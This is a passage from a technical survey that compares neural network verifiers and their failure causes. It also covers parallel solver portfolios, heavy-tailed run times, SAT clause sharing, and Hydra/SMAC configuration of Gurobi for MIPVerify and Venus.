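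König and colleagues counted why runs failed and found that GPU runs rarely failed for lack of time. On the MNIST networks with ReLUs, BaDNB left 1,312 queries unsolved, all because of errors. β-CROWN had 251 errors and only 2 runs that hit a resource limit, and MN-BaB had 301 errors and 96 such runs. Errors also far outnumbered other failures on CIFAR. Over both datasets, only about 4% of the failed GPU runs hit a resource limit. Most of the errors had no clear explanation.

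The CPU tools behaved differently on the two datasets. On MNIST, errors caused about 18% of their failures, and timeouts and memory limits the rest:

- VeriNet timed out on 697 of the 701 queries that it did not solve.
- nnenum ran out of memory on all 746 of its unsolved queries. With ten times as much memory, 30 GB, it solved only 79 more and timed out on the others.
- Neurify had 1,000 errors, the equivalent of ten whole networks. It accepts images stored as arrays with two or four dimensions, and many of the networks expect three.

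On CIFAR, about 71% of the CPU failures were errors. Marabou, Neurify, nnenum and VeriNet each had 1,400 errors, which suggests that the same 14 networks caused them in all four tools. König and colleagues ran every CPU tool through DNNV and note that the standalone versions might have avoided some of these errors. DNNV also contained an older version of VeriNet.

The average running times also mix speed with support, because an unsolved query counts as 3,600 seconds even if the tool stopped early with an error. BaDNB averaged 1,760 seconds on MNIST, but only about 13 of those seconds came from queries it solved. β-CROWN averaged 96 seconds on the same queries, and about 95 of those seconds came from the 61 queries it failed to solve. It took only about a second on average for the others, so a faster tool could save almost no time on them.

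Other types of layer make the differences in support more obvious. These are the numbers of solved queries at radius 0.012, with a dash where König and colleagues did not run a tool because it lacked support:

| Networks | Queries | Marabou | VeriNet | BaDNB | β-CROWN | MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, max-pooling | 400 | 5 | – | 85 | 128 | 115 |
| CIFAR, max-pooling | 100 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 64 |
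| MNIST, tanh | 600 | – | 556 | – | 319 | 0 |
| CIFAR, tanh | 600 | – | 0 | – | 497 | 0 |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 600 | 0 | 581 | – | 306 | 305 |
| CIFAR, sigmoid | 600 | 0 | 0 | – | 538 | 338 |

Sigmoid and tanh are smooth, S-shaped activation functions. On a single CPU core, VeriNet solved far more of the MNIST queries with these functions than any GPU tool, but it solved none of the CIFAR queries with them. MN-BaB is supposed to support tanh but returned an error on every tanh query.

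Adding these networks to the ReLU ones gives 7,900 queries, of which β-CROWN, the best single tool, solved 5,863. Choosing the best tool for each combination of dataset and layer type would solve 6,943, or 18% more. This gain is much larger than any in the comparison of ReLU networks, but a user could get most of it from a list of what each tool supports. If a tool stops at once on an unsupported network, the user doesn't even need the list and can start the next tool after the error. Such gains also disappear as developers fix their tools, whereas a speed difference between two algorithms is likely to last longer.

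### Proofs, violations and the radius

The queries that the GPU tools solved were mostly unsat on MNIST (2,180 of 2,308) and mostly sat on CIFAR (2,262 of 2,364). Good results on CIFAR therefore mostly show that a tool is good at finding violations, and the rule of using one tool per dataset may partly amount to using one tool for proofs and another for violations.

Proofs are worth counting separately because they determine how robust a network can be said to be, and because several tools use a quick search for violations only to stop early. When König and colleagues counted only proofs, the ranking of the tools changed in several places. On CIFAR, BaDNB proved 86 queries, β-CROWN 61 and MN-BaB 16, and every query MN-BaB proved was also proved by another tool. The three GPU tools together proved 102, so the gain over BaDNB may be as high as 19% for proofs, compared with 1.4% for all queries.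 These numbers are small, however, and the 16 additional proofs could come from one or two networks.

The radius mattered most for the CPU tools on MNIST. Marabou was far behind the others at small radii but matched or overtook them at large ones. Over all nine radii, it solved 784 queries that no other CPU tool solved, the most of any CPU tool, although it solved 9,457 in total against VeriNet's 15,800. Almost all of Marabou's answers, 9,290, were proofs. On CIFAR, the tools' marginal contributions barely changed with the radius. Neurify had the largest at most radii and solved 1,059 queries that no other CPU tool solved.

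The ranking of verifiers can also depend on the time limit. *PEREGRiNN* (2020) compared five verifiers on 300 robustness queries, with one core each. Neurify proved many more than the others when the time limit was very short, but never more than 150 however long it ran. König and colleagues found a smaller effect on GPUs. On MNIST, MN-BaB solved more queries than β-CROWN at first, but β-CROWN had solved more by the end of the hour.

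### CPU and GPU tools at equal cost

A GPU tool has far more computing power than a CPU tool on one core, so giving both the same time limit is unfair. König and colleagues used cloud prices to correct for this. A small CPU machine cost $0.0464 an hour and a GPU machine $2.176, or 46.9 times as much. They left the CPU tools with an hour and divided the GPU tools' limit by this ratio, which gave about 77 seconds. They call the result illustrative because it rests on many assumptions and the priced machines are not the ones they used.

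The exchange rate depends on how one uses the machine. In the 2023 study, König and colleagues gave a price ratio of only 1.4 between two machines with 32 CPU cores each, one with a GPU and one without. This ratio is consistent with the exchange rate if the CPU machine runs 32 queries at once, one per core, because each core then costs about 1/45 as much as the GPU machine. A user with a single urgent query cannot use the other 31 cores in this way, so the GPU is much better value for them.

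With a limit of 77 seconds, the GPU tools still solved almost as many queries as before. β-CROWN no longer solved 2 of its 2,247 MNIST queries and 9 of its 1,828 CIFAR queries. BaDNB had the largest drop, 115 queries on CIFAR, but still solved 2,217, compared with 915 for Neurify, the best CPU tool. For ReLU networks at radius 0.012, a GPU tool was therefore the better choice at equal cost as well as equal time.

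The CPU tools still contributed on MNIST, where Marabou had 44% of the total marginal contribution over all nine radii and VeriNet 24%, more than any GPU tool. On the CIFAR networks with ReLUs, no CPU tool had a marginal contribution above zero. The Shapley values that König and colleagues report for all eight tools together do not fit the definition and are best ignored. For example, nnenum solved 1,754 MNIST queries at radius 0.012. Each solved query adds at least an eighth of a point to nnenum's Shapley value, so its share of the total must be at least 9%, but the reported share is 3%.

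### The 2022 competition and later evidence

König and colleagues calculated the same measures from the VNN-COMP 2022 results to see whether the pattern held there too. They left out one entrant, CGDTest, because it was incomplete and had given many wrong answers. The tools ran on machines of roughly equal cost, so the results needed no price correction.

Among the GPU tools, which now included a newer version of VeriNet, there was almost no complementarity. β-CROWN solved the most queries in all three categories, and neither MN-BaB nor VeriNet had a marginal contribution above zero in any of them:

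| Category | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | VeriNet | Best CPU tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 448 | 433 | 435 | 411 (nnenum) |
| Convolutional and residual | 312 | 254 | 259 | 122 (Marabou) |
| Complex | 191 | 125 | 60 | 24 (PeregriNN) |

The CPU tools complemented each other strongly in the convolutional category. Marabou solved 122 queries, and all the CPU tools together solved about 239, nearly twice as many. Even with GPU tools included, Marabou was the only entrant to solve 36 of the convolutional queries, and VeraPak, another CPU tool, was the only one to solve 2 others. Adding the CPU tools to β-CROWN would therefore have raised its total in this category from 312 to at least 350, or by 12%.

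König and colleagues think that differences in benchmark size and diversity most likely explain why one GPU tool dominated the competition but not their own experiments. They tested local robustness on 79 networks, compared with 17 in the competition. They also point out that competitors see the benchmarks in advance and adapt their tools to them, whereas König and colleagues used default settings.

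The second difference may matter more than König and colleagues suggest. Nearly all failures of the GPU tools in their experiments were errors, which a developer who has seen a network beforehand can fix before the competition starts. If so, a tool's users would see the complementarity they measured, while its developers could remove much of it. Running the adapted tools on all 79 networks would distinguish between the two explanations, but König and colleagues did not do this.

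Later evidence bears more on the strength of the leading tool than on complementarity. König's thesis of October 2025 repeats the 2024 comparison with the same eight tools and the same counts, and concludes that no single algorithm represents the state of the art. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that α,β-CROWN won both tracks that year. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track queries in 2026. A combination of tools could have settled at most 209 more, a gain of 6.6%, and fewer if every tool failed on some of them. Ladner and colleagues' tables do not show how many queries only one tool solved, but one could calculate the exact gain from the result files they publish for each tool.

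## Running several solvers on the same query in parallel

A parallel portfolio starts k solvers on the same query at once and takes the first answer, which removes the need to predict the best solver for that query. If one solver crashes or stops without an answer, the others keep running, so the query stays undecided only if none of them answers within the time limit. Portfolios therefore cope well with errors, which caused nearly all the failures of GPU tools in König and colleagues' experiments.

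### What a race costs

Suppose solver i needs t_i seconds for a query when it runs alone. If every solver has its own core and none slows the others down, the race takes

wall-clock time = min_i t_i

This is the running time of the virtual best solver, which Lindauer and colleagues accordingly equate with a parallel portfolio that has no overhead. All k cores work until the first answer arrives, so the total cost is

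CPU time = k · min_i t_i

or slightly less if a solver stops early. On a single core that divides its time equally among the solvers, the race also takes k · min_i t_i seconds. A race therefore costs at most k times as much as the fastest solver for that query, whichever solver that is. A selector offers no such guarantee, because one wrong choice can turn a one-second query into a timeout.

A comparison at equal cost gives the race the same total CPU time as a single solver. With a cutoff of τ CPU seconds, each of the k solvers gets τ/k, and the race solves a query only if the fastest solver needs no more than that. In the earlier example with solvers A, B and C and a cutoff of 100 seconds, this gives:

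| CPU time (s) | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | Query 5 | PAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10 | 20 | timeout | 5 | timeout | 407 |
| A and B, 50 s each | 20 | 40 | 60 | 10 | timeout | 226 |
| A, B and C, 33 s each | 30 | 60 | 90 | 15 | timeout | 239 |
| Virtual best solver | 10 | 20 | 30 | 5 | timeout | 213 |

Racing A against B takes twice as long as the virtual best solver on every solved query, but this adds only 13 seconds to the PAR10 score. That is far less than the race saves by solving query 3, on which A times out. C is never the fastest, so including it adds another 13 seconds with no benefit.

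A race fails to solve a query when even the fastest solver needs more than its share of the time. If A took 60 seconds on query 2 instead of 20, the race between A and B would time out on it and score 418, while A alone would score 415. Unequal shares can help. With two thirds of the time for A and one third for B, the race would solve query 2 again and score 240.5. According to *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?*, Gagliolo and Schmidhuber proposed a method in 2006 that keeps adjusting the shares as new running times come in.

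The solvers can also run one after the other on a single core. Running A for 50 seconds and then B for 50 seconds scores 223 in the original example, slightly better than the race, because A doesn't have to share the core on the queries it solves quickly. Starting with B scores 230. *Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification* (Beyer and Wehrheim, 2019) reports that CPAchecker won the 2013 software verification competition by running one type of analysis for up to 100 seconds and then switching to another.

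### Risk and running time

Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997), in *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems*, took the idea of a portfolio from finance. An investor who doesn't know which company will succeed buys shares in several. Likewise, someone who doesn't know how long an algorithm will take can divide the computing time among several algorithms. The quantities to weigh are the mean running time and the risk, usually measured as the standard deviation of that time.

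*Algorithm Portfolio Design* (Gomes and Selman, 1997) works out which portfolios are best for a puzzle similar to sudoku, in which the solver completes a partly filled N × N table so that every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. Gomes and Selman ran randomised search strategies 10,000 times each on an empty 20 × 20 table and counted backtracks, the points at which the search hits a dead end and undoes a choice. The Brelaz-S strategy was more likely than R-Brelaz-R to finish within about five backtracks, but R-Brelaz-R was more likely to have finished by any later point.

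They could then calculate the performance of any mixture. A race is still running after x backtracks only if every copy in it is still running. With n₁ copies of one strategy and n₂ of the other, this has probability

P(X > x) = P(A₁ > x)^n₁ · P(A₂ > x)^n₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of backtracks that single runs of the two strategies need. This is a shorter form of the formula that Gomes and Selman used.

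The best mixture depended on the number of processors:

- With two processors, two copies of R-Brelaz-R had both the lowest mean and the lowest standard deviation.
- With five, replacing two of the five copies of R-Brelaz-R by Brelaz-S lowered the mean but slightly raised the standard deviation, so the choice depended on how much risk the user accepted.
- With 20, the best portfolio was 20 copies of Brelaz-S, since at least one of so many copies was likely to finish very early.

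Running two complementary strategies together can still be worse than running several copies of one of them. When 20% of the table's cells were already filled, R-Brelaz-R was ahead of the other strategies throughout, so mixing strategies could not help.

### When copies of one solver help

Running copies of a solver with different random seeds can save CPU time as well as wall-clock time. Suppose a solver takes one second in 90% of its runs and 1,000 seconds in the other 10%, depending only on the seed. A single run takes 100.9 seconds on average. If two copies run in parallel and both stop when the first one finishes, they take 1,000 seconds only 1% of the time, so the average falls to 11 seconds. The two cores together use 22 CPU seconds on average, about a fifth of what the single run needs. Researchers call this a superlinear speed-up because two cores make the solver more than twice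 as fast.

Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, found an extreme form of this variation in real solvers. On one 11 × 11 table, half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of the runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not finished after a million. The average number of backtracks does not settle as more runs are added, because a single very long run can change it at any time.

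They modelled these running times with heavy-tailed distributions, in which the chance of a very long run decreases only as a power of its length:

P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−α), with 0 < α < 2

A smaller α means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite for every α in this range, and the mean is also infinite if α is at most 1. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the tail becomes a straight line whose slope gives α. In eight experiments on solvable problems, the estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.67. A real search cannot last forever, so the infinite mean and variance are approximations, but Gomes and colleagues argue that the upper limit on run time is too large for practical runs to reach.

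By the same formula, if k independent copies race, the chance that all of them are still running after x backtracks is about C^k · x^(−kα), so the exponent grows in proportion to the number of copies. The SAT solver Satz had an α of 0.36 on a logistics planning problem. Three copies raise the exponent to 1.08, enough for a finite mean, and six raise it to 2.16, enough for a finite variance.

Gomes and colleagues attribute the long runs to a few critical variables that largely determine the rest of the solution. A search that starts with these finishes quickly, but one that makes a bad choice early can spend exponential time in a part of the search space with no solution. On the logistics problem, about 2% of runs found a solution within 200 backtracks, while 70% took more than 100,000. Fifty parallel copies would therefore have about a 64% chance that at least one finds a solution within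 200 backtracks, using at most 10,000 in total.

A single core can get much the same benefit by restarting. In the example with 90% fast runs, stopping each run after one second and trying a new seed would take 1.1 seconds on average, which is better than any race of copies. Gomes and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to a hundredfold from frequent restarts. Wörz and Lorenz proved in 2021 that restarts are useful for every algorithm with a long-tailed running time. Gomes (2001), in *Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research*, attributes the success of both restarts and portfolios to eliminating the heavy tail and exploiting the short runs.

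Running copies of a solver that makes no random choices wastes the additional cores, because all the copies finish at the same time. If a solver's running time follows an exponential distribution, as in Cameron and colleagues' extreme case, then on average k copies finish k times as fast as one but use the same total CPU time.

Problems without a solution also seem to benefit less from parallel copies. Gomes and colleagues found heavy tails on most of the larger solvable problems but on no unsolvable problems. The running times on two unsolvable tables followed a gamma and a normal distribution, which both have thin tails. This makes sense because a lucky choice shortens the search for a solution far more than it shortens a proof that none exists. However, Gomes and Selman saw one strategy occasionally prove quickly that a table had no solution, so copies may still save some time on proofs.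 If verifiers behave similarly, copies with different seeds should help mainly on sat queries whose violations are hard to find.

According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), Marabou's portfolio mode runs the same query in every worker and takes the first answer. Each worker uses a different random seed, which changes the random choices made in part of the search. Marabou's other parallel mode, split-and-conquer, divides the query into subqueries and gives each idle worker a different one. By default, it splits the input ranges if the network has at most ten inputs, and otherwise it splits on the cases of individual ReLUs.

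*PICID* (2025) describes a verifier that splits a query into subqueries. The query is sat if any subquery has a violation, and unsat only if every subquery is unsat. Splitting makes better use of extra cores on unsat queries because the workers share the work of a proof instead of repeating it. In constraint solving, splitting has produced gains on up to 128 processors.

### SAT portfolios and shared clauses

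The SAT solver ppfolio showed that simply running existing solvers in parallel can work well. *A Review of Literature on Parallel Constraint Solving* (2018) describes how its author, Olivier Roussel, picked five solvers based on their results in the 2009 SAT competition and specified which of them to run for a given number of cores. The solvers do not communicate. A later portfolio, p3S, chooses its solvers for each formula based on which ones did well on similar formulas.

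ManySAT (Hamadi, Jabbour and Sais, 2009) and Plingeling let the competing solvers share what they learn. When a modern SAT solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. For example, if setting x to true and y to false leads to a contradiction, the solver adds the clause "x is false or y is true". This clause follows from the original formula, so any other solver working on the same formula can add it too and skip that combination.

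A plain race can at best match the virtual best solver, because each member does what it would do alone. If the members share clauses, one can skip work that another has already done, so the race can beat the virtual best solver. However, every solver then has to store the clauses it receives and keep checking them. Short clauses are more useful because they rule out more assignments. A clause with one term excludes half of them, a clause with two terms a quarter, and a clause with eight terms only one in 256. ManySAT therefore exchanges only short clauses, and Plingeling mostly exchanges clauses that fix the value of a single variable.

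*A Multicore Tool for Constraint Solving* (Amadini, Gabbrielli and Mauro, 2015) presents sunny-cp2, which runs several constraint solvers at once and lets them cooperate. It could outperform an imaginary selector that always picks the best solver for each problem, which is evidence that cooperation can beat perfect selection. On optimisation problems, it also beat a fixed portfolio of the best solvers when both used one, two, four or eight cores.

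In neural network verification, a learned clause might state that three particular ReLUs cannot all be active in any violation. Copies of one verifier could exchange such clauses fairly easily, but unrelated verifiers would first need a common format for them, and some, such as set-propagation tools, may never produce any. A looser form of cooperation from software verification may suit unrelated verifiers better. Beyer and Wehrheim describe verifiers that output which part of a program they have verified, so that another tool can work on the rest. Similarly, a branch-and-bound verifier that ran out of time could pass on the input regions it had not settled.

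### Solvers that share a machine

Solvers on different cores slow each other down, which the calculations so far do not account for. The cores of a processor share a large cache and the connection to main memory, and a SAT solver constantly reads clauses from memory. If ten solvers run at once, each has less of the cache, so it reads from the slower main memory more often and competes with the others for access to it.

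If running the solvers in parallel makes each one s times slower, the race takes s · min_i t_i seconds of wall-clock time and k · s · min_i t_i seconds of CPU time. In the race between A and B with 50 seconds each, a slowdown of 1.5 would raise the PAR10 score from 226 to 239. With a slowdown of 2, B would need 60 seconds for query 3 and time out, which would raise the score to 428, worse than running A alone.

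Most studies of portfolios, including Gomes and Selman's, calculated the running time of a race from solvers that ran alone. In *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?* (2021), Kashgarani and Kotthoff actually ran the solvers together. They used 39 SAT solvers and 381 formulas from the 2018 SAT competition, a machine with 32 cores and 128 GB of memory, and a cutoff of 5,000 seconds per solver. They also trained two selectors, based on random forests, that pick one solver from the features of a formula. The better one had a PAR10 of 12,588 seconds, running its chosen solver alone on the machine, and the single best solver scored 17,586. The races did as follows:

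| Solvers running at once | Runs that timed out | PAR10 of the race (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (virtual best solver) | 47% | 9,256 |
| 10 | 69% | 13,062 |
| 20 | 80% | 17,099 |
| 30 | 85% | 19,970 |
| 32 | 86% | 21,674 |

A race of ten solvers was slightly worse than the selector, although it used ten cores instead of one. A race of 20 barely beat the single best solver running alone, and a race of 32 was clearly worse. These figures favour the races, because they are based on the assumption that the fastest of the 39 solvers is always among those running. On the other hand, Kashgarani and Kotthoff left out 19 formulas whose features took more than two hours to compute. A selector would have trouble with such formulas, while a race needs no features.

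A selector also performs worse when the other cores are busy. When Kashgarani and Kotthoff scored their selectors on running times measured with ten solvers running at once, the better one had a PAR10 of 19,888, against 13,062 for the race. The race answers a single query sooner, but a user with thousands of queries can use the selector to process ten at a time.

At most 27 of 14,859 runs in this experiment ran out of memory, so the slowdown came mainly from competition for the caches and memory access. Memory limits could matter more for neural network verifiers such as nnenum, which often ran out of memory in König and colleagues' comparison. A race that gives each verifier only a fraction of the machine's memory could leave queries unsolved for the same reason.

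GPU verifiers are harder to run in parallel than CPU solvers. A branch-and-bound verifier fills the graphics card's memory with a large batch of subproblems and bounds them all at once. Two such tools on one card have to use smaller batches or risk running out of memory. They also take turns using the processor, like two solvers sharing a CPU core. Giving each tool its own card avoids this but doubles the hardware cost. A cheaper option is to pair one GPU verifier with a CPU verifier that runs on otherwise idle cores. This pair would be worth trying where CPU tools solve queries that GPU tools cannot, as Marabou did in the convolutional category of VNN-COMP 2022. Kashgarani and Kotthoff measured only CPU solvers, not how much two verifiers would slow each other down on one GPU.

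### Running a few well-chosen solvers

Since both a single choice and a large race have drawbacks, Kashgarani and Kotthoff, in *Automatic Parallel Portfolio Selection* (2023), tried something in between. Their method predicts each solver's running time on a problem, together with the uncertainty of the prediction. It always runs the solver with the best prediction, and adds others whose predicted range of running times overlaps enough with that solver's. It therefore runs one solver if the prediction is clear and up to ten if it is not. They tested it on five sets of problems and measured the actual running times in parallel:

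| PAR10 (s) | Single best solver | One selected solver | Top ten by prediction | Subset chosen by overlap | Mean size of subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, 2018 | 5,459 | 4,657 | 5,134 | 4,484 | 6.5 |
| MaxSAT, 2019 | 11,386 | 9,363 | 8,258 | 8,141 | 6 |
| SAT, industrial, 2011 | 14,268 | 11,735 | 8,922 | 8,591 | 9 |
| SAT, main track, 2016 | 21,940 | 19,066 | 16,189 | 16,189 | 10 |
| SAT, 2018 | 20,629 | 13,470 | 16,235 | 13,884 | 5.5 |

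MaxSAT, which asks for an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, had only seven solvers, so its "top ten" includes all seven. The chosen subset beat the single selected solver on four of the five sets, by 4% to 27%. On the 2018 SAT set, the single selected solver had a better PAR10 score, although the subset had a slightly lower average running time (1,518 seconds against 1,615) when each timeout counted only as the cutoff time.

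The scores measure only the time until an answer arrives, not the number of cores used. On the 2011 SAT set, the subset used nine cores on average to lower the PAR10 by 27%, which is worthwhile only if the cores would otherwise be idle.

Measuring running times for every number of parallel solvers takes a lot of computation, so it is useful to know whether a selector needs them for training. *Parallel Portfolio Selection with Parallel Data Training*, a chapter of Kashgarani's dissertation, compares selectors trained on data from solvers running alone with selectors trained on data from up to ten running together. The two types made significantly different choices, but their overall rankings did not differ significantly. The selectors trained on data from solvers running alone had the best average rank, 4.1, compared with 6.1 for those trained on data from ten at once. With only five sets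 of problems, the test could detect only differences of more than 6 ranks, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

A solver can also choose a search strategy while it runs. *Parallel Strategies Selection* (2016) divides a constraint problem into many subproblems, tries several strategies on a sample of them, and uses a statistical test to pick one for the rest. This worked better than running several strategies in parallel, even though the selection was sometimes wrong. Branch-and-bound verifiers also produce many similar subproblems, so they could choose their splitting rule the same way.

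### One wrong member makes the whole portfolio wrong

A parallel portfolio returns the first answer any of its verifiers gives, so one unsound verifier can make the whole portfolio unsound. If three verifiers each give a wrong answer on a different 1% of the queries, the portfolio can be wrong on up to 3%. The risk is greater when a bug also makes a verifier faster. A verifier that wrongly skips part of its search can report a false "holds" before a correct verifier finishes, and the portfolio then returns the wrong answer. A selector is exposed only to the errors of the verifier it picks.

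A few wrong answers can cancel out a portfolio's gains. Under the VNN-COMP 2026 scoring rules, one wrong answer lost as many points as 15 correct ones earned. VeriNet gained 18 MNIST queries from its pairing with nnenum in König and colleagues' comparison, and two additional wrong answers would outweigh that gain.

A portfolio can easily catch wrong "violated" answers by replaying the reported input through the network, as the VNN-COMP organisers do. This takes a single evaluation. The other solvers should keep running until the check is complete, so that the portfolio can discard the answer and continue if the check fails. Rounding can still make a borderline violation pass in one program and fail in another.

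A "holds" answer has no such simple test, but some verifiers produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. PICID records its proof steps while it searches. In its parallel mode, each worker records the proof of its own subqueries, and one worker adds the final steps that combine them. A portfolio that accepted only checked proofs would no longer have to rely on its members being correct, but it would have to leave out every tool that cannot produce a proof and include the checking time in its total time.

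Software verifiers use a less demanding alternative called correctness witnesses. Beyer and Wehrheim describe these as files in which a verifier records facts that help prove a program correct. A second verifier uses these facts to repeat the proof, often with a different technique. It still has to do some work of its own, and users have to trust it, but an error goes undetected only if both verifiers make it.

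Without proofs or witnesses, a portfolio can wait until two members agree. This removes much of the benefit of a portfolio, because a query that only one member can solve remains undecided. In the three-solver example, even with 100 seconds and a separate core for each solver, two solvers would agree on queries 1, 2 and 4 after 40, 60 and 10 seconds, respectively. Query 3, which only B solves, would remain undecided. The PAR10 score would be 422, worse than that of A alone.

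Comparing answers is more practical before the portfolio goes into use, when a developer can run all the candidate verifiers to the end on a sample of queries and look for contradictions. A violation that passes the replay check proves that any verifier that answered "holds" was wrong, unless the two treat rounding differently. This comparison misses errors that all the tools share, for example because they use the same library to read the network file, and wrong "holds" answers on queries for which no tool finds the violation.

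## Constructing a portfolio by automated configuration

The portfolios described so far combine existing solvers. A developer can also create new members by searching one solver's parameter settings for configurations that complement each other. This takes computing time but little expertise, and it can work even when only one good solver exists.

### How SMAC searches for a configuration

Algorithm configuration starts from a solver, the set Θ of all its possible configurations, a set Q of training queries and a cost c, such as the running time with timeouts penalised as in PAR10. The task is to find the configuration with the lowest total cost:

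θ* = argmin_{θ ∈ Θ} Σ_{q ∈ Q} c(θ, q)

Ideally, θ* should also do well on queries outside Q. Trying every configuration is infeasible, because a solver with 62 parameters and only two possible values for each would have 2^62 configurations, about 4.6 quintillion.

*Sequential Model-Based Optimization for General Algorithm Configuration* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2011) introduced SMAC, which many later studies use. SMAC first runs the default configuration on a random training query. It then repeatedly fits a model to all the running times measured so far, uses the model to propose new configurations, and tests these against the incumbent, the best configuration found so far.

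The model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts configurations into groups by a series of tests, such as whether some parameter exceeds 0.3, and predicts a configuration's running time from earlier runs in the same group. SMAC builds ten trees, each from a different random sample of the data. It uses the average of their predictions as its forecast and their spread as a measure of uncertainty. Trees work well with parameters that select between methods, whereas earlier model-based approaches could only handle numerical parameters.

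To decide what to try next, SMAC calculates how much time each candidate can be expected to save compared with the incumbent:

EI(θ) = f · Φ(v) − exp(μ + σ²/2) · Φ(v − σ), with v = (ln f − μ)/σ

Here f is the incumbent's mean running time, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted logarithm of θ's running time, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the incumbent takes 100 seconds. The model's central estimate is 90 seconds for one candidate, with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), and 150 seconds for another, with much more (σ = 1). The expected improvements are about 10 and 14 seconds, so SMAC chooses the second candidate even though its central estimate is higher, because it has a real chance of being much faster than the incumbent. If the candidate turns out to be slower, SMAC keeps the incumbent. SMAC also tests a random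 configuration after each one that the model proposes, so that the model isn't trained only on its own proposals.

SMAC first runs a new configuration on one of the queries that the incumbent has already run on, then on two more, then on four more, and so on. It drops the configuration as soon as its average is worse than the incumbent's on the same queries, so it drops most bad configurations after only a few runs.

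In experiments with CPLEX, a commercial MIP solver with 76 parameters, five hours of search with a five-second cutoff per run lowered the mean running time from 4.87 to 1.20 seconds on one set of problems and from 0.74 to 0.35 on another. Long cutoffs were a problem for this first version of SMAC because it did not stop slow runs early. With a cutoff of 10,000 seconds, one search made only 49 runs in two CPU days, and 15 of them timed out. Hutter and colleagues note that a limit of 100 seconds would have been enough for all 49. Verification queries can take hours, so they pose the same difficulty.

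### How Hydra finds specialists

König found that verification queries differ too much for a single configuration to do well on all of them. One configuration of the MIP solver Gurobi was 500 times faster than the default on one query and timed out on another that the default could solve. No single configuration improved the mean CPU time significantly.

Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Hydra*, dealt with such cases by building a portfolio in rounds and changing the cost after the first. In round k, a candidate's cost on a query is

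c_k(θ, q) = min( c(θ, q), c(P_{k−1}, q) )

where P_{k−1} is the portfolio from the previous round and its cost is that of its best member. A candidate thus gets its own time where it beats the portfolio and the portfolio's time everywhere else. It loses nothing by failing on queries that another member already solves.

Two queries are enough to see the effect. Suppose the cutoff is 100 seconds and the first round produced a configuration D that takes 40 seconds on each query. The search then comes across three others:

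| Configuration | Query 1 (s) | Query 2 (s) | PAR10 | Hydra's score, round 2 | Hydra's score, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 16 |
| F | 2 | timeout | 501 | 21 | (member) |
| G | timeout | 3 | 501.5 | 21.5 | 2.5 |

An ordinary search would choose E and reject F and G. Hydra adds F in round 2 because it scores F on query 2 with D's 40 seconds instead of the timeout, which gives F an average of (2 + 40) / 2 = 21. The portfolio now takes 2 seconds on query 1 and 40 seconds on query 2. In round 3, E would score (2 + 30) / 2 = 16 and G (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5, so Hydra adds G. D is no longer the fastest on either query and can be removed.

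Xu and colleagues rejected the older idea of training each new algorithm on the queries that are hard for the portfolio and choosing by average time. Suppose the portfolio takes 20 seconds on each of two types of hard query. An algorithm that takes 25 seconds on both has a better average than one that takes 0.1 seconds on one type and 100 seconds on the other. The search would add the first algorithm, which never beats the portfolio, and would then repeat the mistake.

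Hydra was designed for portfolios from which a selector picks one configuration per query, so its score ignores the CPU time that the other members use in a parallel portfolio. After round 2 of the example, D and F together use 4 CPU seconds on query 1 and 80 on query 2, an average of 42, which is slightly worse than running D alone. The parallel portfolio uses less CPU time than D alone only after round 3, when F and G together average 5 CPU seconds.

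Xu and colleagues tested Hydra with an older configurator than SMAC, on a SAT solver with 41 parameters. On random formulas, PAR10 fell from 1,167 seconds for the single configuration found in the first round to 631 for the portfolio after seven rounds. A selector choosing among 17 strong existing solvers scored 814. On a mixture of six types of formula, Hydra lowered the score from 249 to 3.1 and tied with the selector that used the 17 solvers. Building each portfolio took about 70 CPU days. *Hydra-MIP* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2011) then applied the method to MIP solvers, which several verifiers use to solve their queries.

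### Gurobi portfolios inside MIPVerify and Venus

König, Hoos and van Rijn (2021), in *Speeding Up Neural Network Verification via Automated Algorithm Configuration*, used Hydra and SMAC to build a portfolio for MIPVerify, a verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. They configured only Gurobi, the solver MIPVerify uses, which it had always run with default settings. König's thesis reports a larger version of the study that adds Venus, another MIP-based verifier. Venus looks for dependencies between ReLUs, for example that one must be inactive whenever another is active, and uses them to skip parts of the search.

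The search covered 62 Gurobi parameters. Some are choices, such as which of five rules the simplex algorithm uses to pick its next variable, and others are numbers. Each configuration had to run on one core. Hydra ran for four rounds. In each round, two independent SMAC runs searched for 24 hours each, for a total of 192 hours per portfolio plus validation time. The best configuration of each round joined the portfolio, so a finished portfolio had at most four. At the end, König discarded the configurations that had not lowered total CPU time on a separate validation set. Hydra does not account for the CPU time used by running members in parallel, and this step corrects for that.

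König used three sets of queries:

- The first network is the provably robust digit classifier with 500 ReLUs that was the slowest to verify in Tjeng and colleagues' study.
- The second, mnistnet, is a digit classifier from the Venus repository. For each classifier, the portfolio trained on 92 images and used another 92 for validation.
- ACAS Xu consists of 45 collision-avoidance networks with 172 queries, of which 20 served for training and validation. Only Venus took part. MIPVerify timed out on more than 80% of these queries, and if every configuration times out, SMAC cannot tell which settings are better.

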